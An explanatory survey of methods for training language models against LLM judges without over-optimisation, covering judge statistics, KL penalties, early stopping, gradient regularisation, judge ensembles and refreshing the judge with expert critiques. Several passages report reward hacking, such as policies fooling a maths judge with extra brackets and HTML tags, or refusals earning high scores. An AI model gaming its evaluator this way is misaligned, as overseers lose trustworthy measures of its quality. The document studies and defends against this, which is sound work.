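Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the judge's ρ² should be at least 0.4 for the method to be worth using, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. By the calculation above, 0.4 corresponds to about 82% agreement, which many judges of open-ended answers don't reach. Arawjo's software doesn't report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen is the minimum for the statistics to work at all, and is far too few to separate two close checkpoints.

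The same paper found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, this risk was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly. This may be because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks significant.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested PPI and another method on text classification rather than model ranking. On average, both came closer to a reference result than a small number of expert labels alone. The other method did better overall but was less consistent.

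### KL penalties and early stopping

A team can use checks to detect when the judge's score has stopped being reliable, but the checks don't make further training useful. The simplest remedies are to add a KL penalty or end the run, both of which limit how far the policy moves.

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a penalty did little more than early stopping, and none of the four penalty strengths Liu and colleagues tried prevented severe reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues found that a penalty helped a great deal in some settings. The table shows three of these settings, all using Qwen2.5 models. The AlpacaFarm column gives win rates against reference answers, and the maths columns give accuracy on GSM8K.

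| Method | AlpacaFarm, 3B | Maths with LLM judge, 1.5B | Maths with rule-based reward, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 44.2 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

A KL penalty prevented a collapse when a small language model judged the maths answers, but it made almost no difference when a rule judged them. This would be expected if the penalty mainly protects against a bad judge. On AlpacaFarm, the researchers searched for the best strength of each method at each model size, which would be harder for a developer without a trustworthy measure of quality.

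With early stopping, the team doesn't have to choose a penalty strength, but it does have to know when to stop. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found that training on a weak judge led to over-optimisation within a few hundred steps. The point at which this happened varied a lot, even between runs that differed only in random seed, so a team can't reuse the best stopping step from an earlier run. They also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse by further training, which makes frequent checkpoints worth the storage.

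### Gradient regularisation

Gradient regularisation is based on the idea that many exploits are fragile. A judge may overrate a wrong answer because of one odd piece of formatting, in which case a small change to the answer would lose the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that such exploits often correspond to sharp peaks in the reward. To steer training away from them, they penalise the size of the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise the reward fastest:

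objective = average reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly in that direction and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller. Both calculations use the same answers, so the method adds little to the running time. In one set of maths runs, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

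Unlike a KL penalty, gradient regularisation lets the policy move far from the starting model, provided it ends up in a flat region. It did better than a KL penalty in the three settings in the table. The maths results are the stronger evidence because they measure correct answers. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final comparisons, so the method may partly have produced answers that suit GPT-4.1-Nano.

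A better reward still helped more than regularisation did. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 72.9% with the rule-based reward and no gradient regularisation, compared with 67.8% with the language-model judge and gradient regularisation.

A related method keeps the KL penalty but regularly resets its reference to the current policy. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62% to 78%, as judged by a gold reward model, but it made no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already had a win rate of over 82%. Gradient regularisation seems most useful when the reward model is weak, since resets did slightly better with the most accurate of three reward models.

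The size of the gradient may also be a useful warning signal. When a policy trained without regularisation began to fool its maths judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, the gradient grew as true accuracy fell. Developers can measure the gradient's size without a second judge or human labels.

The main risk is that gradient regularisation could encourage hacking if the judge overrates a broad, flat region of answers. The size of the gradient would then be misleading. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no such case. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment may be one, because many differently worded refusals earned high scores, but nobody seems to have tested gradient regularisation on them. The theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens, and the largest model in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments had 3 billion parameters.

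### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges reduces their random errors but not the errors they share. If each of k judges has an error variance v, and any two judges' errors have a correlation r, the variance of the average error is

v × [r + (1 − r) / k]

In the earlier best-of-n example, quality had a variance of 1 and the judge's error a variance of 0.56, so quality accounted for 64% of the lead of the top-scoring answers. With five judges whose errors were independent, that share would rise to 90%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would rise only to 72%, and adding more judges would not raise it above 75%.

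Training can make the judges' shared errors matter more, because when scores are averaged, an answer that exploits every judge keeps its full reward, while one that exploits a single judge gains little. Yue and Vance found this kind of failure in experiments with combined judges, as did Zhou.

Evaluation still needs human labels even when judges are combined. In a demonstration by Arawjo, the researchers combine judges, use a held-out validation set and have two people score a random subset. The judge shows "substantial agreement" with people, yet testing its uncorrected scores still produces a false result that is highly statistically significant.

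Some evidence favours ensembles. Ye and Benton cite a 2024 paper by Coste and colleagues that reports less over-optimisation with several reward models. Several prompts for one model are probably a weaker ensemble than several models, since the prompts all depend on the same knowledge. An ensemble is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but a team should first measure how often its judges make the same mistakes on human-labelled answers.

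### Refreshing the judge during training

The remedies described so far leave the judge unchanged. Ye and Benton tested pausing training when the policy starts to over-optimise, collecting expert feedback on its current answers, and updating the judge before continuing.

In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and in the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project. Each model also served as the weak judge for its task. The expert was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer and scored the answer out of 100.

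Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Ye and Benton treat these gains as the most that training could achieve, and report every other method's gain as a percentage of them.

The baseline used a fixed weak judge. Every 50 to 100 steps, the expert scored the policy's answers, and the researchers stopped training when the expert's scores began to fall and kept the previous checkpoint. This recovered 8% of the achievable gain for the stories (about 3 points) and 39% for the plans (about 7 points). Even well-informed early stopping, as in these runs, can only preserve the best checkpoint that the judge can produce, and with a weak judge that checkpoint may be hardly better than the starting model.

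In the stop-and-update procedure, the researchers first improved the judge's prompt. A strong model read ten answers with the expert's critiques and wrote a scoring rubric for the weak judge. The researchers generated 10 or 20 prompts this way, kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's on other answers, and averaged their scores. They then trained the policy for 50 steps and had the expert score 100 new answers. If the expert's score had fallen by less than one standard deviation, training continued with the same judge. Otherwise they collected new critiques and wrote new rubrics.

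They also fine-tuned the weak judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. In these runs, they updated the judge at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, because the fine-tuned judges were harder to over-optimise.

| Weak judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8% | 39% |
| Updated with new rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on less feedback | about 80% | 100% |
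| Fine-tuned on more feedback | 100% | 100% |

New rubrics helped with the stories but did no better than the fixed judge for the research plans. For both tasks, nearly all the improvement came by the end of the first update. By then, the judge was giving the stories close to full marks, and changing its prompt no longer made much difference. Showing it complete examples of the expert's grading mostly worked worse than giving it rubrics.

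Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more feedback. The rubric runs for the stories used about 3,000 expert samples, which Ye and Benton describe as roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. Their other ratios imply about 7,500 samples for the 80% result and 50,000 for the full gain. If a human expert took 20 minutes over each critique, 7,500 critiques would take 2,500 hours. Fine-tuning on too few samples can also make the judge worse, because its agreement with the expert fell at first.

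The written critiques were essential. A judge trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the best fine-tuned judge, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. With the same amount of data, a judge trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. A team that pays experts to read answers should therefore ask for their reasons as well as their scores.

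Ye and Benton also tested whether the judge updates themselves mattered by restarting the story-writing policy with judges from different stages. The judges from the second and third rounds, which had also learned from the trained policy's answers, recovered the full gain, but the judge trained only on the starting model's answers did not. The later judges were trained on more feedback in total, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of fresh answers from that of extra data, but it fits the idea that a judge needs examples of what the policy has learned to write.

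Measuring the judge's agreement with the expert was only partly useful as a guide. It took around 1,000 samples to get a clear result. Among similar judges, the one with higher agreement was usually better, but in some later rounds the expert's score fell even though the judge's scores still correlated positively with it. A positive correlation should produce an improvement if the update is small enough. Real training steps may be too large for this to hold, or sudden failures such as incoherent or overlong answers may outweigh the gradual gains.

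The largest uncertainty is that a model stood in for the human expert throughout, and no people judged the final stories or plans. Recovering 100% of the gain means that Opus scored the answers as highly as those from a policy trained on Opus's own verdicts. If that policy had picked up habits that Opus scores highly but readers would dislike, training with the refreshed judge may have produced the same habits. Human experts would also disagree with one another, and a team training a frontier model has no stronger model to use in their place. The study covers two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.

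Even so, refreshing the judge has better support than the other remedies for a team that wants to keep training after the judge's score becomes unreliable. It is the only remedy that gives the judge new information about the policy's current answers. It also needs the most expert time, so a team with few expert hours may do better to combine a fixed judge with regularisation and early stopping, and use those hours for the final comparison.
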